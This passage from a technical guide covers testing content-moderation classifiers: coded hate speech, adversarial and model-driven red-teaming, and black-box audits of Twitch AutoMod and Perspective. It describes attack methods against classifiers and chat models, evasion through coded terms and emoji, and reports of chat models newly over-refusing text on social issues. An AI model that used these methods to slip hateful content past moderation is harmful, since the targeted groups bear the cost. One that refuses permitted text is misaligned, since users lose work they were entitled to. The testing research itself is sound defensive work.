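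Writers also combine classes. Of the 1,737 coded expressions that Firoozfar and colleagues found in their data, 257 used at least two. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 identified 39% of these combined expressions without a taxonomy, and 57% with the new taxonomy in its prompt.

### Whether models notice coded posts

The dataset consisted of 1,400 TikTok captions and 600 Bluesky posts, all in English and published between October 2025 and May 2026. Some posts contained terms that earlier studies had linked to coded language, and the rest were a random sample. Two trained annotators independently decided whether each post was coded, marked the coded words, and only then assigned a class, so the taxonomy did not determine what counted as coded. They agreed closely on whether a post was coded (kappa = 0.852). After they settled their disagreements, 44.8% of the posts counted as coded.

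Firoozfar and colleagues then gave three language models the same task with six versions of a prompt. One version had no taxonomy, four used earlier taxonomies and one used the new taxonomy. The table shows the share of posts each model classified correctly.

| Model | No taxonomy | Best earlier taxonomy | New taxonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 78.5% | 80.5% | 84.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.2% | 82.3% | 83.2% |
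| DeepSeek V4 | 79.8% | 80.7% | 82.8% |

Giving a model a list of mechanisms can also make it less accurate. Two of the earlier taxonomies lowered the accuracy of all three models compared with using no taxonomy, perhaps because an incomplete list makes a model more likely to miss mechanisms that are not on it.

GPT-5.4 improved mainly by catching more coded posts. Its recall rose from 60% to 77%, while its false positive rate rose from 7% to 10%. About two-thirds of its gain in accuracy came from the Bluesky posts, which made up less than a third of the data. On TikTok, it was only 0.4 points more accurate with the new taxonomy than with the best earlier one. The taxonomy is a good checklist for test writers, but they shouldn't expect it to improve every classifier by six points.

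A model can also flag a post as coded without understanding it. With the new taxonomy, GPT-5.4 flagged 95% of the posts that contained a formal encoding but identified only 45% of the encoded expressions. Many of these posts contained several coded expressions, and finding any one of them was enough to flag the post. A tester who records only the flag will credit the model with codes it missed, so the test should also ask which words are coded and what they mean.

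English results do not carry over to other languages. Firoozfar and colleagues repeated the experiment on 800 Chinese restaurant and business reviews from Google Maps, taken from *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (Wan, Li and Huang, 2026). About half of the reviews were coded. GPT-5.4 caught 17% of the coded reviews without a taxonomy and 42% with the new one. Sonnet 4.6 caught 54% without a taxonomy and 79% with the new one.

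None of these figures measures how well a model enforces a rule, because many coded posts are harmless. Firoozfar and colleagues suggest using this kind of detection to choose posts for closer examination and warn against removing posts based on it.

### Testing on terms the model has not seen

Researchers with little data often use cross-validation. They divide the data into five parts, called folds, train a model on four of them, test it on the fifth, and repeat until they have tested on every fold. With random folds, the scores overstate the model's performance, as they do with ordinary held-out data, because the same code words appear in training and testing.

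Grouped folds prevent this by keeping all posts from one keyword in the same fold, so the model is always tested on keywords it was not trained on. Firoozfar and colleagues tested two older kinds of classifier this way, one that learns from words and another from short sequences of letters. Both classified about 68% of posts correctly. Labeling every post uncoded would have been correct for 55%, so what the classifiers had learned about some keywords helped only a little with others.

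A tester should group all the variants of a term together, not just identical spellings. The dog-whistle glossary that Mendelsohn and colleagues compiled has 340 terms but more than 1,000 variants. Some terms also share parts. In *IYKYK*, de Kock, Talat and colleagues (2025) studied the vocabulary of Incels, a misogynist forum, where 570 of the 1,401 in-group words contained one of seven common elements, such as "-cel" or "-maxx". The best model they tested had an F1 score of 80 out of 100 at recognising in-group words, but only 71 when they removed those 570. A classifier trained on "gymcel" can more easily recognise "tallcel", so a strict test would put every "-cel" word in one fold.

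Grouped folds cannot keep test terms out of a large language model's original training data, which may already include them or even the glossary that lists them. The 16-point gap between GPT-5.4 and the older classifiers may therefore reflect prior exposure as well as better reasoning. Testers can reduce this problem by including terms that first appeared after the model's training cutoff and reporting those results separately.

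### Emoji

The best-developed test suite for a single kind of coded language is *HatemojiCheck*, which Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *HATEMOJI* along with a training set, *HatemojiBuild*. They read earlier research and 3,295 tweets to find out how people use emoji in hateful posts, and wrote functional tests for seven abilities. In four of the tests, an emoji replaces a threatening verb, the name of a group, an insulting description, or two of these at once. In the others, a negative emoji makes a neutral sentence hateful, a cheerful emoji follows a hateful sentence, or emoji and digits replace letters inside a word.

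The suite has 3,930 cases, made up of 2,126 original hateful sentences and 1,804 minimal changes to them. Some changes make the sentence permitted by replacing the protected group with something like pizza, or the hostile emoji with a friendly one. Others replace the emoji with words, which usually leaves the correct label unchanged. If a classifier catches the worded version but misses the emoji version, the emoji must have caused the miss.

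Kirk and colleagues tested Google's Perspective on sentences containing emoji. It caught 98% of hateful sentences that named the group in words, but 14% of those that used an emoji for the group. When emoji replaced both the group and either the verb or the insult, it caught none of the 288 cases. When the group was named in words, it wrongly flagged 80% of the sentences in which a friendly emoji had replaced the threatening one. It seems to have responded to the group's name and not to the emoji.

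To build the training data, ten annotators wrote realistic sentences with emoji in three weekly rounds, hoping that a model already trained on a large collection of hate speech in words would misclassify them. They also wrote a contrast case for each sentence, bringing the total to 5,912 examples. The researchers retrained the model after each round. The table compares Perspective with the model before any emoji training and after the first round.

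| Share of cases correct | Perspective | Before emoji training | After one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful, emoji for the group | 14% | 33% | 83% |
| Hateful, two emoji replacements | 0% | 3% | 79% |
| Permitted, friendly emoji for the verb | 20% | 42% | 75% |
| Whole suite | 69% | 78% | 88% |

The first round, with about 2,000 examples, produced nearly all the improvement. After the second and third rounds, the model scored 87% on the whole *HatemojiCheck* suite. Its F1 on harder sentences from the annotators also levelled off, rising from 49 to 77 after one round and then staying at about 76. This suggests that the plateau wasn't just a result of the suite's short, simple sentences being too easy. The model's performance on hate speech without emoji barely changed.

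The training left at least one serious weakness. After the first round, the model still flagged more than half of the plain sentences like "My new manager is a woman". The problem is unrelated to emoji, and the researchers found it only because they had included the sentences without their emoji.

General-purpose models are now better at detecting coded language unaided. Without any taxonomy, GPT-5.4 flagged 83% of the posts with emoji codes in the study by Firoozfar and colleagues, though it only had to detect that they were coded.

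### Where the terms come from

Organisations that monitor hate groups publish glossaries, which are the easiest place to start. The Conversation's *Uncovering coded antisemitism online takes both human expertise and AI automation* describes a project at American University that began with 46 terms from the American Jewish Committee's glossary. Researchers trained to recognise antisemitic themes found another 24. The team then built software that finds words used often in a post but rarely on the platform, and checks whether they appear in contexts similar to those of known antisemitic terms.

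Reading posts by hand can reveal uses of coded language that a glossary lacks. For VOX-Pol's *Use of Coded Language by Far-Right Extremists Online* (2025), two researchers collected coded terms, numbers and emoji from the comments on a single TikTok video about a gesture by Elon Musk. In some of the video's 131,000 comments, users explained to newcomers how to use the codes correctly, so a tester can learn both a term and its meaning from them.

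Mendelsohn and colleagues gathered their 340 terms from academic papers, news reports, blogs and wikis. Each entry gives the hidden meaning, the kind of person who uses the term, a source and a real example with its context. Most of the terms are from the United States, and racist, antisemitic and transphobic terms are the most common. A glossary also over-represents codes that outsiders have already noticed, so a classifier may do better on it than on the codes now in use.

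Software can search for coded terms that testers don't already know. de Kock and colleagues collected 19.4 million posts from two forums, Incels and the white supremacist Stormfront, and used a statistical method to pick the 3,050 words on each that seemed most distinctive of the group. Specialists with a background in sociology read ten uses of each word and judged whether it was in-group language. They accepted 46% of the candidates from Incels but 13% from Stormfront, where a tester would have to check about eight candidates to find one usable term.

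Language models can help explain the candidates. Given only a word and a definition of in-group language, Llama 3.3 correctly defined 45% of the Incels terms. With full instructions and ten posts containing the word, it correctly defined 90% of the Incels terms and 74% of the Stormfront terms, more of which are acronyms and symbols that context does little to explain. The examples can also mislead. All ten posts for "apache", a transphobic meme on the forum, were about helicopters.

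Finding terms is harder when most of the text comes from ordinary users. Sasse and colleagues gave several systems a fifth of the known dog whistles in a collection of posts and tested how many of the rest they could find. On seven million tweets, the system with the best overall score found 1.5% of the missing terms, or about two of them, and 10% of its suggestions were correct. Prompting a small language model to list the dog whistles in selected tweets found 60% of the terms, but fewer than one suggestion in 100 was correct. The systems tended to miss emoji, recent terms and phrases with common innocent meanings.

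These precision figures are probably too low. Sasse and colleagues counted a suggestion as correct only if it was in the existing glossary, so a real coded term missing from the glossary counted as a mistake. They also used small language models from 2023 and 2024. Even so, a tester looking for new terms in general social media will probably spend most of their effort rejecting suggestions.

### Innocent uses of the same term

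A test needs more than a list of coded terms. Mendelsohn and colleagues warn that most entries in their glossary have harmless meanings that may be more common than the hidden ones. Antisemites use "the Federal Reserve" as a code, but nearly everyone else who mentions it means the central bank. Hateful groups have also taken terms, such as the Yiddish word "goy", from the people they attack, who still use them.

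Some people use codes to protect themselves. A survivor of abuse might write "DV" so that a platform's filters don't hide a request for help, and people under authoritarian governments use coded language to avoid censorship. Sasse and colleagues caution that a system built to uncover hidden language could expose activists and marginalised groups.

Even carefully built datasets contain mistakes caused by people discussing a coded term rather than using it. To build a large collection of real dog whistles, Kruk and colleagues searched Reddit comments and speeches in the US Congress for terms in the glossary. They then gave GPT-4 the hidden meaning of each term and asked which of 100,000 matching passages used the term in that sense. They ran the model three times and kept only the passages it labelled as coded every time. The result, *Silent Signals*, has 16,550 examples covering 298 terms.

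In an earlier trial on 124 sentences labelled by hand, 95.7% of the uses that this method marked as coded really were. When the researchers checked 400 examples from the finished dataset, the figure was 85.3%. Some of the errors were terms with a different hidden meaning from the one in the glossary, and counting those as correct raised the figure to 89.4%. Most of the remaining errors were passages that referred to the hidden meaning without endorsing it. In one, a congresswoman warned that Muslims abroad feared the campaign against terrorism was becoming a war on Islam. If a tester used the whole dataset as violating cases, roughly one label in ten would be wrong, and a classifier would be marked wrong for correctly allowing criticism of prejudice.

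Each coded case therefore needs to be paired with permitted uses of the same term and a version that states the coded message in plain words. For example, "globalist" can describe an economic outlook or serve as an antisemitic code, so a test set for it might look like this:

| Use | Test case | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Coded attack | A post that blames "globalists" for a plot that antisemites attribute to Jews | Violating |
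| Plain wording | The same post with "Jews" in place of "globalists" | Violating |
| Ordinary meaning | An economist's description of a trade policy as "globalist" | Permitted |
| Discussion | A teacher's explanation of how antisemites use the word | Permitted |

A filter that flags every post containing "globalist" or "Jews" would catch both violating posts but also flag the economist's and the teacher's. The tester can expose this by giving credit for a term only when the classifier gets all four cases right. If the classifier misses both the plain and coded versions, the coded language is not the main problem.

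The coded case also needs enough context to justify its label. Mendelsohn and colleagues put dog whistles, slurs and ordinary group names into 237 hateful sentence templates from *HateCheck* and ran the resulting 7,665 sentences through Perspective. The sentences with dog whistles got the lowest average toxicity scores. This shows that the code lowers the score, but some of the low scores may be correct, because a sentence expressing hatred of "cosmopolitans" attacks no protected group if read literally. Adding an earlier post from the same conversation, or a second sentence that makes the target clear, would make the correct label much easier to defend.

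Some labels depend on how the policy treats intent. A person may repeat a dog whistle without knowing what it means to others, and Kruk and colleagues note that scholars disagree on whether this counts as dog-whistling.

Users may abandon a code once moderators recognise it, so testers should record the date and source of the term in each case and be able to report results for recent terms alone. Publishing a collection of cases can also teach people how to avoid detection. de Kock and colleagues share their data only with verified researchers who agree to use it responsibly, and Firoozfar and colleagues relied mostly on well-known examples and left out details of the most sensitive codes.

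## Searching for new failures with people and models

A test set built from a policy or a glossary covers only the weaknesses its writers thought of. To find others, testers attack the classifier and use its decisions to choose what to try next.

### The loop

In dynamic adversarial data collection, a tester writes an example, records its correct label and immediately sees the model's decision. If the model gets it right, the tester rewrites the example or tries another idea until the model makes a mistake. Other people then check the label. At the end of each round, engineers retrain the model on the new examples, and the testers start again on it.

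*Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (Dinan, Humeau and colleagues, 2019) applied the loop to a classifier for offensive messages. Crowdworkers earned a point, with no cash value, for each message they considered offensive but the classifier labeled safe. They had two tries per point. The researchers collected 1,000 messages in each of three rounds, and another 3,000 from crowdworkers who were not trying to fool a model.

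Seeing the model's decisions changed what people wrote. About 18% of the ordinary messages contained profanity, compared with 2.6% in the first adversarial round and 1.2% in the third. The adversarial messages used more negation and figurative language. A model trained on them had an F1 score of 67.6 on adversarial test messages, while one trained on the ordinary messages scored 41.8. On ordinary test messages, the adversarially trained model scored slightly lower, at 83.7 compared with 88.0.

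### Four rounds of hate speech

In *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) ran the loop on hate speech with 20 trained testers. Over four rounds they produced 41,255 entries, 54% of them hateful. About 15,000 were contrast cases, which the researchers call perturbations.

The first model was trained on about 469,000 entries from 11 public datasets. In round 1, the testers attacked it with their own ideas. For round 2, the researchers gave them a list of likely weak spots, such as counter-speech and rhetorical questions. From then on, half of the entries were contrast cases. In round 3, the testers based their entries on real hateful posts, which they had to alter substantially. In round 4, the researchers also assigned each tester a group to focus on.

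The table shows how often entries fooled the model that testers faced in each round. The last column gives each model's macro-F1 on the same test entries from round 4.

| Round | All entries | Permitted entries | Hateful entries | Macro-F1 on round 4 entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.7% | 64.6% | 49.2% | 60.9 |
| 2 | 34.3% | 38.9% | 29.7% | 60.9 |
| 3 | 27.8% | 20.5% | 35.1% | 74.8 |
| 4 | 27.7% | 23.7% | 31.7% | 76.0 |

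At first the model's main weakness was flagging permitted content, but from round 3 hateful entries fooled it more often than permitted ones did. By then the testers had begun copying real posts, and more of their hateful entries were implicit. Over the whole project, subtle hostility towards a group fooled the models 46% of the time, compared with 18% for threats.

The falling rates are an unreliable measure of progress. Testers became more skilled, which hides some of the improvement, but they also wrote the contrast cases without seeing the model's decisions, which may exaggerate the improvement. The scores in the last column are easier to compare because every model was tested on the same entries. Nearly all of the gain came with the model trained after round 2. Adding the round 4 data to a simpler training mix did not help either, as the score fell from 73.9 to 72.9.

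Accuracy on *HateCheck* rose from 60% for the first model to 95% for the fourth, which did almost equally well on hateful and permitted cases. But the weak spots on the round 2 list resemble the abilities that *HateCheck* tests, so the testers had in effect been preparing the model for that test. The fourth model scored only 76.0 on the round 4 entries, so it was still making many mistakes.

Vidgen and colleagues also found two problems with having a small team write the data. Some testers found a sentence that fooled the model and resubmitted it with one group's name after another, partly to cover more groups and partly to raise their success rate. The researchers banned such templates after round 2. Models also scored substantially lower on entries by people whose writing was not in the training data. After that, about half of each test set came from such writers.

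### More rounds and other sources of examples

Vidgen and colleagues did not collect an equal number of ordinary examples for comparison, so their results cannot show how much of the improvement came from the attacks. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, made that comparison over 20 rounds on a task unrelated to moderation, deciding whether a sentence follows from a paragraph. After four rounds, the model trained on ordinary examples was still more accurate, but by the end, models trained in the loop made 26% fewer errors than those trained on ordinary examples. Each adversarial example cost about twice as much as an ordinary one. Training in the loop gave no advantage on test sets from other sources.

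A team that can run only a few rounds should therefore use them mainly to discover failures, since ordinary labelling might improve the model just as much. A narrow, previously neglected weakness may be an exception, since almost all of the gain in Kirk and colleagues' work on emoji came in one round.

Testers can also run out of ideas. Goldzycher, Röttger and Schneider (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators*, tried a different source of examples in each of four rounds on a German hate speech classifier:

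- **Free writing:** Testers invented their own examples, and 41% fooled the model.
- **Translation:** Software translated English entries from *Learning from the Worst*, and testers checked those that the model got wrong.
- **Newspapers:** The model classified a million sentences from German news articles and flagged 8,056. People checked 3,227 of these and found fewer than 50 that were hateful.
- **Contrast cases:** Testers changed difficult examples from earlier rounds to flip their labels, and 38% of the results fooled the model.

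The newspaper round is an easy way to find false positives, because almost anything the model flags in such a source is a mistake. It is less useful as the only source of new training data. Adding 800 newspaper examples to the original training data lowered accuracy on the German *HateCheck* by 2.1 points, while adding 800 from the free-writing round raised it by 2.8. Adding 800 drawn from all four rounds raised it by 9.8.

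### Models that propose tests

Language models can supply test ideas faster than people can. *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022) introduced AdaTest, in which a language model proposes tests and a person accepts or rejects them and sorts them into topics. The language model uses these choices to propose better tests. In experiments on eight tasks, people found bugs five to ten times as effectively with AdaTest as with existing methods. According to Microsoft's *Partnering people with large language models to find and fix bugs* (2022), the accepted tests also serve as labelled data for repairing the model being tested.

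The person contributes mainly by deciding where to look. *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (2023) describes AdaTest++, which displays topics as a tree of folders and suggests new topics separately from new tests. In one example, a tester checked whether a sentiment classifier treats jobs in sanitation as negative, and it did in four of six tests. The tester could then move up the tree and try other low-status jobs.

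Finding no more bugs with such a tool is weak evidence that none are left. *Collaborative Development of NLP models* (2023) tested a model whose developers had used AdaTest until failures became hard to find. A different tool, CoDev, quickly uncovered about five more groups of failures for each concept.

Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Localization*, automated more of the process to test five content classifiers on Singlish, an English-based creole spoken in Singapore. One language model wrote posts and another analysed the classifiers' output for misses and false positives. A human reviewer discarded posts that made no sense or did not sound local, which left 293 successful attacks in a set of 1,341 examples.

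Most research on fully automatic attacks concerns chat models. It shows that a search that only maximises failures can end up repeating one trick, much as the human testers did with templates. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), a model wrote half a million questions for a chatbot, and 3.7% of them drew an offensive reply. After the researchers trained the question-writing model to provoke such replies, its success rate exceeded 40%, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible".

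Reviewers of this research disagree about whether people are still needed. *Guardians and Offenders* (2025) concludes that automated attacks now succeed more often than human-written ones and are more diverse, whereas *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025) says that researchers find automated attacks limited in creativity and coverage. The "invisible" study suggests using both, because people and models found different failures. About 36% of the questions in a human-written set were offensive, compared with at most 19% of the machine-written ones. Newer tools are also designed to vary the attacks. *PersonaTeaming* (2026), for example, has a model rewrite attacks from the viewpoint of different personas, which testers can write themselves.

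### Why apparent failures are often wrong labels

A search keeps the examples on which the classifier and the label disagree, so it collects labelling mistakes along with the classifier's mistakes. If the classifier is wrong on a share e of examples and the label on a share ℓ, and the mistakes are unrelated, then

share of apparent failures caused by wrong labels = ℓ(1 − e) / [ℓ(1 − e) + e(1 − ℓ)]

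If 5% of labels are wrong and the classifier is wrong 10% of the time, 32% of the apparent failures are labelling mistakes. If engineers reduce the classifier's error rate to 2% but the labels don't improve, that share rises to 72%. Label checking therefore becomes more important as the classifier improves.

Machine-written tests need care. *AEON* (2022) reports that people judged many automatically generated test cases to be unnatural or inconsistent in meaning, and that such cases cause false alarms. Chua and colleagues had three language models label each Singlish post and took the majority answer. Each model's agreement with human experts, measured by kappa, was between 0.68 and 0.72, well below the 0.93 among the people who checked *HateCheck*. Some of the apparent failures in their set are therefore probably posts the classifier judged correctly.

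Automated scoring can mislead a search in the same way. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) used a toxicity classifier to decide whether attacks on a chatbot had worked. The classifier gave a score of 0.99 to a polite explanation that cats cannot be friends with humans. This is a false positive, so someone testing the chatbot would have to discard it, but it would be a finding for someone testing the classifier.

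People under pressure to fool a model also make mistakes, because ambiguous examples are an easy way to get the model to disagree with them. Goldzycher and colleagues told their testers to avoid grey areas. In the first round, people still disagreed about 208 of roughly 2,200 examples, often because a text quoted hate speech without showing whether the writer approved of it. The researchers then asked testers to include a hint of the writer's view. AdaTest++ instead lets testers answer "Not sure", so that doubtful cases don't count as failures.

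### Searching over descriptions

Even a correctly labelled failure may never occur again in the same words, so abstractive red-teaming looks for plain-language descriptions of categories of input that cause failures. Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) developed the method through a fellowship programme run by the AI company Anthropic. In *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, they used it to find ordinary questions that lead chat models to break principles such as "The assistant should not be racist."

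One language model proposes categories of questions, such as questions in Chinese about family roles, and another writes 16 realistic questions for each category. Both models learned from 1.4 million real user questions. The chat model answers the questions, and a trained scoring model rates how badly each answer breaks the principle. The category's score is the average of these ratings.

Rahn and colleagues compared two ways of searching for high-scoring categories. One uses reinforcement learning to train the category-writing model on the scores. The other keeps the five worst question-and-answer pairs found so far, has a language model describe what the questions have in common, and tests variations on that description. With 102,400 questions per search, both methods found much higher-scoring categories than random sampling did in every combination of model and principle tested. The second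 method needed fewer questions to get close to its best result.

Some of the categories were surprising. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-Mini recommended illegal weapons when asked for short lists of prison survival items. Claude 3.5 Haiku often mentioned "aggressive migrants" when asked in Russian for the drawbacks of Paris. The researchers filtered out questions that openly asked for bad behaviour. Their scores show which categories are worse, but not what percentage of answers break a principle.

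The method tests how a chat model behaves, so using it on a content classifier would be an extension. Rahn and colleagues suggest using the categories they find to build classifiers, which is different from testing them. A tester could search over descriptions of posts instead of questions, but the scoring would have to compare each decision with the correct label, whereas a chat model's answer can be bad in itself. It would be easiest to start with categories in which every post is permitted, such as news reports that quote a threat, because the score could then be the share of posts that the classifier flags. To search for violations that the classifier misses, the tester would need people to confirm that the generated posts break the rule.

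### Instructions, pay and protection for testers

The instructions testers receive affect what they find. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods. Some told testers only to make the system behave badly, while others named a single risk. Engagements lasted from 30 minutes to two weeks.

The researchers then rewrote five real sets of instructions in 45 ways and had a language model follow them in 22,500 attacks on chat models. Very broad and very specific descriptions of the risk led to more successful attacks than descriptions in between. Instructions also did better with examples and worse with a definition of the harm. The attackers were models, so human testers may respond differently. Leaving out the definition would also be a poor way to find more classifier failures, because people without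 detailed guidelines label by personal opinion.

An exercise can combine open and assigned targets. In *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen and colleagues let testers write freely at first and assigned target groups later. Free writing can uncover failures the organisers did not expect, while assignments keep testers from neglecting a group or part of the policy. The study did not test the two approaches separately, so its falling error rates do not show which works better.

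Crowdworkers are easier to recruit in large numbers, but they may lack the knowledge to spot specialised failures. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), which used crowdworkers to attack a chat assistant, acknowledges that subject experts might have found other attacks and that manual work is expensive at scale. For hate speech, useful expertise includes knowing where to find real examples and how the targeted group is usually attacked.

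Paying testers for each failure rewards them for repeating whatever works. Wallace and colleagues paid a bonus only if an example fooled the model and other workers confirmed its label, which discourages bad labels but not repetition. Vidgen and colleagues paid £16 an hour regardless of results, and their testers still used templates, so removing the bonus may not be enough. An organiser could pay the full bonus only for the first example of each failure type, and a smaller one for examples that show how far the failure extends. This would require someone to decide which failures share a cause.

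Automated searches need a similar measure. *AdaT²* (2026), which generates tests for customer-service agents, counts the valid tests and the policy boundaries they cover on each side. A search could not raise the boundary count by repeating one trick.

Testers who study real hate speech need protection from it. Vidgen and colleagues supervised their testers' visits to hateful forums and gave them training, at least one private meeting and a daily team meeting. More than half of the team had been targets of online abuse. Automation reduces the amount of hateful text people have to write, but they still have to read it to check the labels. Work on false positives can often use harmless material, such as the German newspaper sentences.

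### Whether tests aimed at one model are fair

Examples chosen because they fool a particular model put that model at a disadvantage. In round 2 of an experiment by Dinan and colleagues, crowdworkers had to fool a model trained on adversarial messages from round 1, so its F1 on the round 2 messages was zero by design. A model trained on ordinary messages scored 10.8. On the round 3 messages, which workers had aimed at a later model, the round 1 model scored 32.1 and the model trained on ordinary messages scored 12.3. A comparison on the round 2 messages alone would have favored the weaker model.

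Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, used each of 18 models in turn to remove the examples that were easy for it from four datasets on language understanding and common sense. On one dataset, most models scored 80% to 90% before filtering, but none scored above 45% on the examples left after filtering with the strongest model. The ranking changed depending on which model did the filtering, and models built on the same base as the filter did especially badly. Human labellers were also more likely to have disagreed about the remaining examples. Filtering an existing dataset is different from writing new attacks, but a smaller check on two datasets written to fool models found a similar pattern.

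These are good reasons not to use a red-team set to rank classifiers or to estimate how often a classifier fails. They matter much less when the purpose is to diagnose faults. If testers show that a classifier flags people who quote hate speech to condemn it, the classifier has that fault regardless of how they found the examples.

Failures found on one model often affect others as well. Goldzycher and colleagues built a German test set by attacking their own classifier, and the original version of that classifier had a macro-F1 of 62.3 on it. Perspective scored 61.0 and OpenAI's moderation service 69.5, although neither had been a target. The set was much easier for GPT-4, which scored 83.3 with five examples in its prompt.

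Attacking several classifiers makes a test set less specific to any one of them, but the set can still put those classifiers at a disadvantage against others. Chua and colleagues used their Singlish examples to compare 13 moderation systems, including Amazon's and Microsoft's, which were among the five they had attacked. Only 22% of the examples came from the attacks, which limits the disadvantage. A buyer could rank the products on the other 78% and use the attacks to see where each one fails.

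## Running the tests on a live system

On a live service, other software can remove a post before the classifier scores it, and the operator's threshold determines what happens to a scored post. An outside tester usually sees only the final decision, so they have to design the test to show which part of the system produced it.

### What surrounds the model

Twitch, a live-streaming platform where viewers chat alongside the video, has several layers of moderation. Streamers can turn on AutoMod, which uses machine learning to hold suspect chat messages until a moderator allows or denies them. AutoMod has separate filters for categories such as misogyny and disability, each with five levels from no filtering to maximum. Streamers can also ban particular words, and viewers can filter the chat on their own screens.

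*Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (Shukla, Chong and colleagues, 2025) found signs of another, undocumented layer. Some of the test messages reached neither the chat nor AutoMod's queue. Most of these contained particular slurs, so the researchers inferred that Twitch runs a blocklist ahead of AutoMod. The list seems to protect some groups more than others. With the filter for race, ethnicity and religion turned off, the blocklist accounted for 37% of the anti-Black hate that the system caught in two datasets, compared with 6% of the anti-Jewish hate and 9% of the anti-Muslim hate. A tester who assumed that AutoMod had caught every missing message would have overestimated how well its model worked.

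Length limits can also affect results. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text and that this limit was undocumented. OpenAI advises customers to split long texts into pieces of under 2,000 characters, but *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann and colleagues' audit of five commercial services, notes that OpenAI doesn't explain what to do if only one piece is flagged. Two platforms using the same service could therefore treat the same post differently.

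Most commercial services return scores and leave the customer to choose a threshold. Of the five in the audit, only Perspective gave real guidance on how to choose one. Google warned customers not to rely on its scores at all. An audit of such a service therefore tests the model at a threshold the auditor chose, which may not be one that any platform uses.

### Silent updates

Operators can also change the model without telling anyone. Perspective's developers retrained it without publishing version numbers. *Bye Bye Perspective API* describes how researchers used a later version to rescore *RealToxicityPrompts*, a collection of text openings for testing language models. About 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way, which cut the number labelled toxic by 49%. The same rescoring changed the ranking of 37 language models in a widely used benchmark, although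 the models had not changed.

OpenAI offers its moderation model under a single name ending in "latest" and may change the model behind that name. The test date is therefore the closest thing an outside tester has to a version number.

Repeating the same test at regular intervals can reveal changes in how a live system behaves. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, built a monitor that submits Wikipedia text about 421 social issues to OpenAI's moderation service every two weeks, and prompts GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek to repeat the text. In August 2025, GPT-4.1 began refusing far more text about Israel. In early September, GPT-5 began refusing text about medication abortion. OpenAI had announced neither change, and the monitor cannot show what caused them.

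Those two changes were in chat models, but the method works for any classifier that accepts text. Because nearly all of the Wikipedia text should be permitted, the monitor mainly detects new false positives. To detect whether a system has started missing more violations, a tester would also need to include violating text.

### Programming interfaces and consumer products

Researchers usually test AI companies' systems through a programming interface, while most people use a website or app. In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) sent 100 sensitive statements to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 by both routes during one week in October 2025. Two human raters and two language models then judged which answer in each pair was more restricted. The table shows how many of the 100 statements received a more restricted answer by each route. In the remaining cases, the judge saw no difference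 or the raters could not decide.

| Judge | Gemini: website more restricted | Gemini: interface more restricted | ChatGPT: website more restricted | ChatGPT: interface more restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 18 | 9 | 18 | 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42 | 6 | 78 | 5 |

Lipphardt and colleagues conclude that the websites are consistently more restrictive than the APIs. The evidence is weak. Human raters found a gap of two statements per company, which could easily be chance, and the language models' estimates of the gap varied widely. A separate classifier that assessed each answer on its own rated Gemini's website as less restricted than its API.

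The answers did differ in length, with ChatGPT's about twice as long on the website and Gemini's a third longer through the interface. Some of this difference could be because the researchers gave their instructions as a system prompt in the interface but as part of the message on the website. The study measured chatbot answers rather than moderation decisions, but its results are a good reason to test the consumer product directly before drawing conclusions about it.

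### Setting up a black-box audit

An auditor first has to keep the test messages away from real users. Shukla and colleagues surveyed 43 large platforms for one that offered both private test areas and configurable machine-learning filters. They chose Twitch, where they could post to their own streams without an audience. One automated account sent messages, another recorded what appeared in the chat, and a third recorded what Twitch's AutoMod filter held. The researchers compared these records with the original list and found the messages that had disappeared. Testing a commercial moderation service is simpler because the text never appears on a public platform.

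The next step is to match the system's categories to the labels in the test data. A dataset might label posts only as hateful or not, while a service returns separate scores for insults, threats and identity attacks. Hartmann and colleagues listed each service's categories, picked those that best matched each dataset and used the highest score among them. This makes a service more likely to flag both hateful posts and permitted ones. On Twitch, AutoMod's records used internal labels such as "ableism" that did not appear in the documentation, so the auditors had to work out which filter each referred to.

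The auditor then fixes every setting that might affect the result. For their main test, Shukla and colleagues set all four discrimination filters to the maximum level. To test a single filter, they turned off the others. Lipphardt and colleagues worked from one location, started a new conversation for each statement, cleared the browser's stored data and randomised the order of the statements. These precautions matter most for consumer products, which may respond to a user's history.

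For each message, the log should contain:

- the exact text and the full response
- the date and time
- the model's name and version, if the operator discloses them
- the threshold, filter levels and any policy text supplied to the model.

Large audits take long enough for the system to change partway through. At the Twitch auditors' rate of 0.43 messages a second, one set of accounts would need almost three days to send 107,000 messages. Twitch also kept banning the accounts, so the team had to create 30. Hartmann and colleagues ran their main tests in March and April 2024 and got consistent results when they repeated them in June and July. An auditor could also resend a small fixed set of messages every few hours to help identify when the system changed.

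The auditor should tell the operator about the failures before publishing them. Shukla and colleagues, who contacted Twitch before publication, acknowledged that their test messages had broken its terms of service. They cited a US court case, *Sandvig v. Barr*, as protection for this kind of research. Researchers in other countries cannot assume the same protection.

### What AutoMod caught

The Twitch audit took place between December 2024 and January 2025 and used over 107,000 comments from four public datasets. DynaHate is the collection that Vidgen and colleagues built over four rounds of attacks on a classifier. The table shows results with all four discrimination filters at their strictest setting. Messages that the blocklist stopped count as caught.

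| Dataset | Type of text | Hateful messages caught | Permitted messages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
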